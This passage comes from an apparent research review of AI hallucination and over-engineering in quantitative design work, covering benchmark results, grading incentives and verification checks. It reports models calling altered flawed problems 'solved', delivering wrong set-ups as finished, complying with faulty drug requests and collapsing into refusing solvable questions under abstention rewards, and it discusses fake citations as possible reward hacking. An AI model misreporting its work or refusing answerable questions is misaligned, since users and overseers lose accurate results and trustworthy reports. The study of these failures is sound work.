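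Zhao and colleagues warn about this effect in their PolyBridgeBench results. With the loose budget, for example, Kimi K2.5's working bridges were cheaper on average than Gemini 3 Flash Preview's. But Kimi solved only 35 levels, and none of the 40 that combine several difficulties such as heavy loads, forbidden regions and limited materials. Gemini's average covers 160 levels, including 22 of those 40, so Kimi's lower average may have nothing to do with economical design.

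Dividing each cost by the reference cost solves part of the problem. In the imaginary case, A has an excess ratio of 1.1 at both sites and B has 1.5 at the first, which ranks them correctly. But the two averages still cover different sites, and some sites may allow more waste than others. A model that succeeds only where a simple, heavy bridge is enough might show more or less excess than a better model, depending on how expensive the reference bridges are at those sites.

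Comparing two models only on the problems that both solved avoids this, but the sample is smaller and leans towards easy problems. For Kimi and Gemini, it could include at most 35 of the 189 levels, so the success rates would have to appear next to the comparison.

The same selection affects measures of effort. Zhao and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.3 model calls per solved level under both the loose and the strict budget, although it solved 154 levels with the loose budget and only 96 with the strict one. The average doesn't reflect this difference because it excludes all the calls spent on unsolved levels.

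A rough calculation can put them back. Each level allowed up to three calls, so suppose that every failed level used all three. The number of calls per working bridge is then

- loose budget: (154 × 1.3 + 35 × 3) ÷ 154 ≈ 2.0
- strict budget: (96 × 1.3 + 93 × 3) ÷ 96 ≈ 4.2

A working bridge took about twice as many calls under the strict budget. Anyone paying for the calls would care much more about this figure than about the 1.3.

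Recovery rates have a similar weakness. PolyBridgeBench measures how often a model builds a working bridge after an earlier one failed in the simulation, counting only levels where it had an attempt left. With the loose budget, Gemma 4 31B recovered on 37.9% of these levels and Gemini on 33.3%, though Gemini solved nearly twice as many levels overall. Gemini solved most of those on its first attempt, so the levels where it needed to recover were probably the harder ones.

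### What to report

A report should give validity and success as separate rates, each calculated over all problems. With the loose budget, Qwen3-VL-Plus produced at least one legal bridge on 92.1% of the levels in PolyBridgeBench but a working bridge on only 12.2%. The validity rate alone would overstate the model's design ability, while reporting only the success rate would hide that it could usually follow the construction rules. Zhao and colleagues count a level without any legal bridge as a failure in the success rate, so a model can't raise its score by giving unusable answers to the hardest problems.

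For the designs that work, evaluators should report the spread of the signed excess as well as its average. A model that always uses 15% more material than the reference is probably rounding up by one standard size. Another model with the same average might match the reference nine times out of ten and use two and a half times the material on the tenth, which a user would want to know. Evaluators should also state whether the reference is a proven optimum, because if it isn't, the true surplus could be larger.

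Failed designs should stay in the report with the reason for each failure. An invented support, a broken length limit and a beam that misses its safety factor by 20% need different corrections, and a report that gives only the average cost of the successful designs omits all three. Negative values of the signed excess show which failures came from leaving material out. A beam can also fail with a positive excess, for example when its material is in the wrong place.

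The last item is the cost of all attempts, including the failed ones, divided by the number of working designs. In a benchmark, this covers model calls and simulation runs, plus the material for any physical prototypes. In the imaginary case with two bridge sites, if Model B's failed bridge cost $25,000 to build, Model B's cost per working bridge is $37,000, compared with $20,900 for Model A.

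## How often do models hallucinate in quantitative work?

Published hallucination rates for quantitative work run from under 2% to 60%, but the studies count different things. One counts error labels on failed designs, another counts wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, and a third counts individual claims in a model's reasoning. To interpret a rate, readers therefore need to know what the study counted and out of what total. Most of the models tested are also old now.

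### Failed engineering designs

Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring hallucination in engineering design. They gave their EngDesign tasks to 12 models and model settings, with three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate at 34.4%, compared with 29.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then read failed answers from three models and labelled every type of error they found. The table shows the breakdown of labels for two of those models.

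| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Broken constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Textbook pattern that does not fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Computation error | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Two of the three models received about twice as many hallucination labels as computation-error labels. For the third, o4-mini, computation errors made up 9.0% of the labels. Computation errors were therefore a small part of the problem for all three models.

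These percentages must be shares of labels, although Guo and colleagues describe them as shares of failures, because each column adds up to 100% even though one answer could receive several labels. The percentages are consistent with 14 hallucination labels out of 113 for Gemini and 15 out of 114 for Claude.

The difference matters because hallucinations often come with other errors. For example, o4-mini's answer with the invented compliance received three labels: missing knowledge, a misapplied textbook pattern and hallucination. The model's design for the small robot received four. An answer whose main result is an invented number can add more labels to the other categories than to hallucination.

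Claude failed about 77% of its attempts, which corresponds to roughly 78 of the 101 tasks. If the annotators labelled one failed answer per task, 15 hallucination labels would mean that about 19% of the failed designs, or 15% of all designs, contained a hallucination. These estimates are rough because the three attempts at a task can fail in different ways.

Even the 15% excludes any invented loads in designs that passed the simulation, because the annotators looked only at failures.

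### What agreement between models can show

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, where they "empirically bound hallucination risk to 1.7%". This figure estimates how many of the benchmark's own reference answers are faulty, not how often models hallucinate on engineering questions.

The benchmark has 57,750 questions in nine engineering fields, and GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and the reference answers. Seven models answered more than 5,000 of the questions. Three other models scored each response from 1 to 5 against the reference answer, and Naser and colleagues averaged the three scores.

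No human experts had verified the reference answers, so the researchers looked for signs of errors in them. They reasoned that if a reference answer was wrong, a strong model would usually still answer correctly, and the judges would then mark it down for disagreeing. They therefore flagged the questions on which the strongest models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1) scored 3.0 or below, which made up 1.7% of the total.

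This method can catch isolated mistakes. If GPT-5 Mini makes a mistake in one calculation, three other models are unlikely to make the same one, so their answers will disagree with the reference. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a number isn't a random error.

It reveals much less about errors that models share. If a reference answer multiplied by a compressor's efficiency instead of dividing by it, as models tended to do in Düzkar's test, the strong models might well repeat the mistake and score highly. OpenAI's models wrote, answered and judged the questions, and Anthropic's answered and judged them, although Naser and colleagues argue that the models in these three roles share no training pipeline.

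The cut-off of 3.0 could also miss real faults. The judges scored whole responses, including how well they explained the subject, so an invented constant in the reference might lower a correct response's score by only one point. The cut-off could also flag sound references, because a strong model can score 3.0 when the question is hard or when it proposes a good design that differs from the reference. The 1.7% is therefore not a reliable upper limit, even for the reference answers.

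The benchmark's failure rates are more informative about the models themselves, but they aren't hallucination rates either, because a low score can come from any kind of mistake. GPT-5 scored 2 or below on 0.1% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 17.8%. All seven models did worst on design questions.

### Wrong answers to physics questions

Deutsch and Oca tested GPT-5.1 on two standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics concepts. They used 20 questions on mechanics and 26 on electricity and magnetism, and asked each one 100 times. They gave the model a screenshot of each question and required a single-letter answer. It was right in 1,525 of 2,000 mechanics trials (76.25%) and 1,485 of 2,600 trials on electricity and magnetism (57.12%).

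Deutsch and Oca call the wrong answers hallucinations, meaning confident but incorrect outputs. Under the narrower definition used here, the results give only an error rate, because a wrong "C" could come from a misread diagram, a common misconception about forces or an invented fact, and the letter alone doesn't show which. The model also doesn't have to supply a load or a dimension that it could make up.

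The number of trials also makes the result look more precise than it is. Asking the same question 100 times shows how consistent the model is, but the score still depends heavily on which 20 questions the researchers chose. In mechanics, GPT-5.1 answered eleven questions correctly every time and three others 98 times out of 100. It never answered another three correctly, and those three account for 300 of its 475 wrong answers. Without them, it would have scored 1,525 out of 1,700, or about 90%.

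The model picked the same wrong letter all 100 times on two of the three questions it never got right, so repeating those questions and taking the most common answer would not have helped. Repeated answers from one model, like answers from different models, can agree and still be wrong.

### Whether students notice

Deutsch and Oca also asked 38 engineering students to judge four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with a short explanation. Two of the solutions were right and two were wrong.

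| Solution shown to the students | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). They were therefore better at spotting wrong solutions than at recognising right ones. One passage in the paper says the opposite, but a later passage is consistent with the counts.

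Students who used AI more frequently tended to make fewer correct judgements, with a correlation of −0.36. Deutsch and Oca interpret this as weaker detection of hallucinations. But their measure counts all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The frequent users may have been too suspicious, too trusting or both.

The survey probably also made the students more careful than they would be when copying an answer the night before a deadline, because it asked them directly whether each solution was correct. The survey included only two wrong solutions, so the 7.9% could change a lot with different questions.

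### Mathematics in real chats

Most tests use questions that researchers wrote or selected, but *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) used real conversations. The sample was 400 chats from a public collection, each with two questions and two replies. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%). The rate was 60% in chats about "Math & Number Problems" and 33% in chats about science, physics and the environment.

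These chats date from April to August 2023. Nearly half came from vicuna-13b, a small open model, and only five (1.25%) came from GPT-4. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 60% figure to any model that people use for engineering now.

The 60% figure for mathematics is also uncertain. The 800 replies are divided among 24 topics, an average of about 33 per topic. If mathematics had that many, the 60% would be compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 75%.

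Ren and colleagues count a reply as a hallucination if it is incorrect, contradicts itself or conflicts with what the user asked. This definition includes ordinary algebra mistakes. It also includes a reasoning failure in which the model didn't invent any quantity. When asked whether an object falling from 100 m lands with the same energy it gained by being lifted to that height, the model answered "No", then gave the same formula for both energies.

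Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 conflicted with the user's request, for example by answering a different question. Another 9 contradicted something within the conversation, and the remaining 157 conflicted with known facts. Counting only the conflicts with known facts would lower the overall rate from 31.4% to 19.6%.

### Claims in chemistry reasoning

Chemistry allows a more exact count, because a program can check many statements about a molecule against its structure. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check on claims about functional groups, small arrangements of atoms such as a carboxylic acid, in the written reasoning of several models. They counted a claim as fabricated if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and any reference answer.

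They followed one model, Chem-R, through its training:

- Before any chemistry training, 34.7% of the claims were fabricated.
- After training on worked chemistry examples, the rate was 22.1%.
- After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, it was 22.6%.
- After further training that rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning contained no fabricated groups, it was 4.3%.

Rewarding correct answers alone did not reduce fabrication, but the last stage did, without hurting the model's performance on the tasks. The model's reasoning stayed about as long, so the reduction did not come from writing less. However, the reward and the final measurement both concerned functional groups, so the 4.3% figure is weak evidence about other claims the model might make, such as a boiling point.

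Correct answers often came with fabricated reasoning. In one task, where Chem-R had to work out a molecule from a description, 35% of its 3,300 responses contained a fabricated group. About 41% of the responses gave exactly the right molecule, and nearly a third of those contained a fabrication. In one case, the model described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none, then gave the correct molecule.

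This can happen because the model barely uses these claims. Li and colleagues took 669 correct responses and replaced a functional group in the reasoning with a wrong one, which made 34 of the answers wrong. The same kind of change in the question made 276 wrong. Errors in the reasoning probably affect the answer more often in engineering calculations, where a model might invent a load and then calculate a beam size from it.

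### The rates side by side

The table collects the main figures. For the physics tests, it shows the share of wrong answers.

| Study | Models | What the study counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hallucination labels | Error labels on failed designs (about 113) | 12.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hallucination labels | Error labels on failed designs (about 114) | 13.2% |
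| Guo and colleagues | Those two and o4-mini | Computation-error labels | Error labels on failed designs | 6.2–9.0% |
| Naser and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 | Low scores, as a sign of a faulty reference answer | More than 5,000 questions | 1.7% |
| Deutsch and Oca | GPT-5.1 | Wrong letters, mechanics | 2,000 trials on 20 questions | 23.75% |
| Deutsch and Oca | GPT-5.1 | Wrong letters, electricity and magnetism | 2,600 trials on 26 questions | 42.88% |
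| Ren and colleagues | 25 models from 2023 | False, contradictory or off-target replies | 800 replies | 31.4% |
| Ren and colleagues | Models from the same set | The same, in mathematics chats | Replies in that topic | 60% |
| Li and colleagues | Chem-R before chemistry training | Fabricated functional groups | Claims about structure | 34.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Chem-R after the final training stage | Fabricated functional groups | Claims about structure | 4.3% |
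| Li and colleagues | Chem-R as released | Responses with a fabricated group | 3,300 responses to one task | 35% |

The models can't be ranked by the last column because its percentages have different denominators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 13.2% is a share of the errors in failed designs, while GPT-5.1's 23.75% is a share of all answers to a physics test. The only fair comparisons are within a study, such as Chem-R before and after training.

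The rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Real chats include many easy requests, whereas a test can consist entirely of prompts designed to cause errors. For example, the 94% acceptance rate for fake npm packages comes from requests that all named a package nobody had published.

### One set of answers, six rates

An invented example shows how much the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a model answers 100 beam problems, 60 of them correctly, and each answer contains 10 numbers that a checker can trace to a source. In 20 of the answers (15 wrong and 5 right), the checker finds a total of 30 hallucinated numbers. The checker also assigns 60 error labels to the 40 wrong answers, and 15 of the labels are for hallucination.

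| What the rate describes | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Wrong answers with a hallucinated number | 15 ÷ 40 | 37.5% |
| Error labels that are for hallucination | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% |
| All answers with a hallucinated number | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Right answers with a hallucinated number | 5 ÷ 60 | 8.3% |
| Numbers that are hallucinated | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3% |

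The same 100 answers could be used to report a hallucination rate of 3% or 40%, so people could choose the figure that suits whether they want to sell the model or make it look bad.

The rates also respond differently when the model changes. If a new version of the model still has 15 hallucination labels but its other error labels fall from 45 to 15, the hallucination share doubles from 25% to 50%, although the model hallucinates no more than before. The share could therefore rise in a future version of EngDesign just because models had learned more engineering and made fewer other errors.

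The rate per number has the opposite weakness, because extra numbers in an answer lower it. If each answer also repeated ten numbers from the problem statement, the rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, even though there would still be 30 hallucinations.

Longer answers, on the other hand, are more likely to contain at least one hallucination. If each number has an independent probability p of being hallucinated, the probability that an answer with n numbers contains at least one is

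1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each number independently has a 3% chance of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one hallucination is 26% in an answer with 10 numbers and 78% in one with 50. Real hallucinations tend to cluster, since one invented load leads to others, so the true figures would probably be lower. Even so, a rate that seems negligible per number can be a serious problem in a long design report.

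For an engineer, the share of all answers with a hallucinated number is probably the most useful of the six measures, because one invented load can spoil a design. The share among correct answers also matters, because a check of only the final result would miss those hallucinations, and inventing numbers in the same way could produce a wrong answer on the next problem.

### Newer models and surplus material

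The newest general-purpose model in the table of studies is GPT-5.1, several versions behind GPT-6-Astra. The best evidence here on newer models comes from the flawed twins, where GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rejected all 30 impossible problems, which suggests they seldom calculate with a contradictory number on problems of that kind. This result isn't a hallucination rate, because nobody checked every number in their answers to ordinary problems.

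None of these studies counts surplus material toward a hallucination rate either. Unless an EngDesign task limits the material, an over-built beam passes if it meets every other requirement, so the people who label errors never see it. Berger and colleagues did count over-built parts, but not as hallucinations.

An image-processing task in EngDesign shows why hallucination and over-engineering need separate counts. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove noise from an image, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, the model added a bilateral filter (a second kind of smoothing) to a standard median filter. This three-step solution scored 69.4 out of 100, while the simpler two-step one scored 73.0. Guo and colleagues call this over-engineering, and a count of hallucinations would not include it.

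## Why do models over-build and make up numbers?

Four causes seem plausible: grading that favours guesses, a tendency to go along with faulty requests, a poor grasp of space and mechanics, and long reasoning that adds steps. Training experiments support the first for made-up answers to factual and mathematical questions. There seem to be no comparable experiments on over-built designs.

### Grading that rewards guesses

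OpenAI's 2025 paper compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that is 60% sure of a bearing's friction coefficient would earn 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn

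p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. At 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The paper traces the wrong guesses to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Grading explains why later training doesn't remove these guesses.

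Of ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Benchmarks don't train a model directly, but developers use the scores to choose between models and methods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how this scoring could make a method that reduces hallucination look worse. The method has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. On 4,326 short factual questions, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each error lost a point, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models tested showed the same pattern.

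The researchers also told the models how they would score the answers. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. Without the double-checking method, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Changing the reward in training

To show that scoring causes guessing, researchers have to change the score during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two small models and four sets of factual questions. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 0 for "I don't know". The table shows the average results when the models had no documents to consult.

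| Model | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abstaining counts as wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abstaining earns 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

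This is strong evidence for the scoring argument, because the reward was the only difference between the two kinds of training. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in large commercial models has the same cause.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar effect in mathematics. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training only on solvable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined just 2% of 246 unanswerable problems. When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, it declined 90%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed, declining 1% of the unanswerable problems instead of none. The chemistry model Chem-R also kept fabricating functional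 groups until its reward accounted for them.

However, penalising errors can teach a model to refuse everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If the model loses points overall by answering, training makes it answer less, even on questions it would get right. Once it hardly ever answers, it gets almost no feedback that some answers would earn points. The training term that normally pulls the model back towards its original behaviour fades at the same time. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in their test stopped answering questions it could still solve. Che and colleagues suggest making the model always answer and state its confidence, then withholding the low-confidence answers.

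*KARL* (2026) also reports a collapse into abstaining under fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards and their models kept answering, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

Models do not always settle on the behaviour that would score best, so the scoring argument predicts which way training pushes a model but not how far it will go. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave "I don't know" the same score as a right answer, so a model could get full marks by never answering. Qwen3-8B still abstained on only 27.5% of a set of hard science questions.

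Another reply to OpenAI, from an article in The Conversation, is that companies have a financial reason to prefer fast, confident answers whatever the benchmarks reward, because checking whether an answer is certain enough takes extra computation. This is plausible, but the training experiments don't test it.

### The same argument applied to designs

The scoring argument can be extended to over-building, though this is an inference, not a published finding. Suppose a grader gives 1 point if a design stands and 0 if it fails. If a bigger design is always more likely to stand, the best policy is to choose the largest size allowed.

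The table applies this to the one-metre bookshelf. Its probabilities are invented to illustrate a model's uncertainty about the weight of the books. The last column subtracts 0.01 points for each millimetre of thickness.

| Board thickness | Chance of holding | Score if only holding counts | Score with a cost term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 mm | 60% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 25 mm | 90% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 40 mm | 98% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
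| 60 mm | 99% | 0.99 | 0.39 |

If the score depends only on whether the board holds, the 60 mm board is best. With a penalty for thickness, the 25 mm board is best, because going up to 40 mm adds only 0.08 to the chance of holding but subtracts 0.15 points. A strict limit of 25 mm would also make the 25 mm board the best choice. A limit of 60 mm would still allow the 60 mm board, so a limit prevents waste only if it is close to what the job needs.

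PolyBridgeBench only partly fits this explanation. Gemini overspent when cost hardly mattered, but it still left most of the loose budget unused, possibly because extra material adds very little once a design seems almost certain to stand.

The inference also fails where a bigger design isn't safer. When a steel rod hangs from its top end, its own weight produces a stress there of about 0.08 MPa per metre of length. Making the rod thicker doesn't reduce this stress, because the weight and the area that carries it increase in proportion. A heavier bridge deck puts more load on everything underneath it.

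According to Zhao and colleagues, a model's expensive bridges failed to raise its success rate because material in the wrong place doesn't help. Luo and colleagues found a similar limit in their own system, which can resize the parts of a structure but can't change how they connect, so it can't repair a fault in the layout.

### Going along with faulty requests

Models sometimes comply with a request even when they have the knowledge to see that it is wrong. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that treated the brand and generic names of 50 drugs as if they referred to different drugs. A patient might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. An earlier test had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so their mistakes probably didn't come from ignorance.

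GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, but only 21. When the prompt allowed refusal, GPT-4 rejected 32 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. When the prompt also included an instruction to recall the facts about the drugs first, each rejected 47 and gave the right reason. Llama 3 8B also refused more often, but usually without identifying the error.

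The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of faulty drug requests with suitable refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training set, its rejections rose from 12 to 100, and 79 of those gave the right reason. The training may have made it too cautious, since it complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests.

All five models are now old, and a question about drug names is much simpler than a beam calculation. Still, newer Claude models sometimes did something similar with the flawed mechanics problems, stating the flaw, repairing the problem and reporting it as "solved". Complying with a prompt can also lead models to add extra material. In BuildArena, models built more intricate structures because the prompt stressed complexity.

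A model's tendency to comply with a request is hard to separate from the effects of scoring, because training may have rewarded compliance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two by asking 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also increased fabrication in the trained versions but not in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

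Naboulsi's verdict on whether training taught the models to fake citations for reward is "possibly, but not proven". If it had, Naboulsi expected the increase to be largest where faking was most tempting, and it wasn't. The results could also come from models doing what the prompt asked. A prompt that demands a load, a thickness and a safety factor might encourage made-up numbers in much the same way, but the study didn't test this.

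### Weak models of space and mechanics

A model may also get a design wrong because it represents the problem badly. OpenAI's 2025 paper illustrates this with an old kind of program that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the program can't use the word "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

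Textbook formulas can have the same weakness. o4-mini's topology answer used the formula for a solid beam, which has no term for where the material goes and so would give the same stiffness for a good layout and a bad one. Guo and colleagues attribute the mistake to treating a two-dimensional problem as a one-dimensional beam. Better scoring might have led the model to report that it couldn't solve the problem, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing information.

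Some of the bridge errors also seem to come from weak geometric reasoning. Even with the loose budget, members that exceeded the length limit made up 50.9% of GPT-5.2's recorded errors and 60.0% of Kimi K2.5's. A bridge with an overlong member can't succeed, so proposing one doesn't improve a model's results.

The best evidence on over-building comes from the aluminium parts. Berger and colleagues set the same task with and without the solver, so the models probably over-built more without it because they could work out less about stress. However, the system with the solver also explicitly flagged over-engineering, which may have led the models to trim their designs.

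### Longer reasoning

Each extra step in a chain of reasoning is another chance to add an assumption or a part. Shi and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original puzzle says the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that information the puzzle has many solutions, but a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

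The 18 is a made-up input, and the reasoning after it makes the answer look rigorous. But long reasoning can also reveal that information is missing. A model trained with some unanswerable problems also reasoned at length, and it concluded that there was too little information.

Other evidence is also mixed. GPT-4o added an unnecessary filter to an image-processing task when told to reason step by step, but OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. R1 differs from V3 in training as well as answer length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

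### Experiments that would separate the causes

A fair test would use one set of design problems and change one thing at a time. The table shows what each change could reveal.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Train two copies of a model, with material cost in the reward for only one | The copy without the cost term over-builds more |
| Compliance | Allow the model to reject the problem, and ask separately whether it is faulty | The model recognises faults either way but acts on them only with permission |
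| Weak mechanics | Provide a solver that reports stresses without commenting on waste | Over-built and under-sized designs both become rarer |
| Longer reasoning | Change only how long the same model may reason | Made-up inputs and unnecessary parts increase with length |

More than one of these results could appear at once. In Berger and colleagues' test, weak mechanics probably caused the over-building that the solver removed. The over-building that remained is consistent with the scoring argument, because a design counted as valid once it passed every check, and a safety factor of 4.9 passed just as well as a factor of 2.

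## Which checks catch these errors, and what do they cost?

A unit check takes seconds and can catch a stiffness that is a thousand times too high, but it can't catch a plausible load that has no source. Unsourced loads and bad layouts each need their own check. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of effort.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and magnitudes | Unit slips, impossible values | An invented load of a believable size | Seconds |
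| Source of each input | Made-up loads, constants and requirements | Values copied correctly from an outdated source | Minutes of reading, or extra model calls |
| Legality rules | Missing supports, overlong members, loads in empty space | A well-formed support that the problem doesn't provide | Milliseconds to run, but someone has to write the rules |
| Solver | Under-sized designs | Surplus material, and invented supports entered as real | From under a second to 39 hours per run |
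| Cost comparison | Surplus material | Faults that don't change the cost | Seconds, once a reference design exists |
| Human engineer | Misread problems, bad layouts, poor assumptions | Plausible errors, especially under time pressure | Minutes to hours |

### Units and orders of magnitude

Most solvers calculate with plain numbers and rely on the user to keep the units consistent. If forces are in kilonewtons and lengths in millimetres, the stiffness of steel must be entered as 210 kilonewtons per square millimetre. Someone who leaves it in megapascals enters 210,000, which makes the steel a thousand times too stiff. The IPE 300 beam that sags by 19 mm would then appear to sag by 0.019 mm.

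In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) had two models turn 50 written briefs into complete set-ups for a topology-optimisation solver, with dimensions, supports, loads and material. Claude Opus 5.5 made this error in the material's stiffness on two of the briefs. A check that the stiffness lies between 0.1 and 1,000 GPa would have flagged both.

The same rule is much weaker against stiffness values that are too low. Yang and Wang divided the stiffness by 1,000 in 47 correct set-ups, and the rule would catch only 14 of them, because steel at 0.21 GPa is still inside the range. A narrower range for each named material would catch more.

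Another quick check is whether the forces and moments balance. Only the moment check catches the beam answers in which GPT-4o and o1-preview had a support pushing the wrong way.

Wong (2026), in *Catching Your AI's Hallucination*, quotes a product manager at the software company Keysight who suggests comparing similar cases, because something is wrong if two nearly identical inputs give very different results. Similar results are much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option 100 times on some physics questions.

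None of these checks would catch the invented load of 60 kN/m used to choose the IPE 500 beam, because the load has the right units and a believable size.

### Tracing each input to its source

To find an invented load, a checker has to trace every number in the answer back to its source or to a stated assumption.

A model can label the source of every value it uses. When GPT-6.1-Sol had to do this for Yang and Wang's 50 briefs, it got 8 of the briefs wrong. The labels flagged all 8 but also most of the correct set-ups, so someone would still have to judge each assumption.

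Letting the model ask questions worked better. GPT-6.1-Sol got all 50 briefs right when it could ask. When it had tools for building and inspecting a set-up but could not ask, it got 44 right and delivered six wrong set-ups as finished, five of which contained a guess at something the brief left out.

The model got that perfect score with a program that held the correct answers replying to its questions, whereas a real client would sometimes be vague or mistaken. It also asked 59 questions, 45 of them about briefs that were already complete. When it could ask only about values it had labelled as assumptions, it asked six questions and got 47 briefs right. Without that limit, Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and got 46 right. Two of its four errors were guessed loads that it could have settled by asking, and the other two were the unit slips.

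Material constants and building standards usually come from sources outside the problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes CoVe-RAG+, a system for such cases. It finds relevant documents, drafts an answer and turns each factual claim in the draft into a question. It then answers those questions from the documents, searches again if its confidence is low, and flags any claims it can't verify.

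The system scored 71.4 on a measure of factual consistency, compared with 60.8 for retrieval alone and 55.9 for self-checking alone. The 28% improvement Joseph reports is relative to self-checking alone, and the improvement over retrieval alone is 17%. Self-checking alone probably did worst because a model that produces a wrong constant from memory can repeat the error when it checks.

Five mechanical engineers also rated 100 answers, and gave the full system 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.8 for self-checking. Some of the remaining errors came from vague questions, and 8% came from answers whose source was an outdated standard. The extra steps add computation and delay. The test used old language models, such as Mistral 7B. It covered facts and documents, so it can't show whether the system would prevent a bad design.

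### Legality rules

Yang and Wang wrote 13 legality rules, which test whether a set-up makes sense before anyone simulates it. The rules reject, for example, a support that touches no part of the structure, or supports that leave the structure free to slide or rotate. Running all 13 usually took about 10 milliseconds or less.

Yang and Wang tested the rules by planting faults in correct set-ups. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written for. They caught only 21 of 226 faults that changed the problem into a different one, because the changed problem was usually just as valid as the original.

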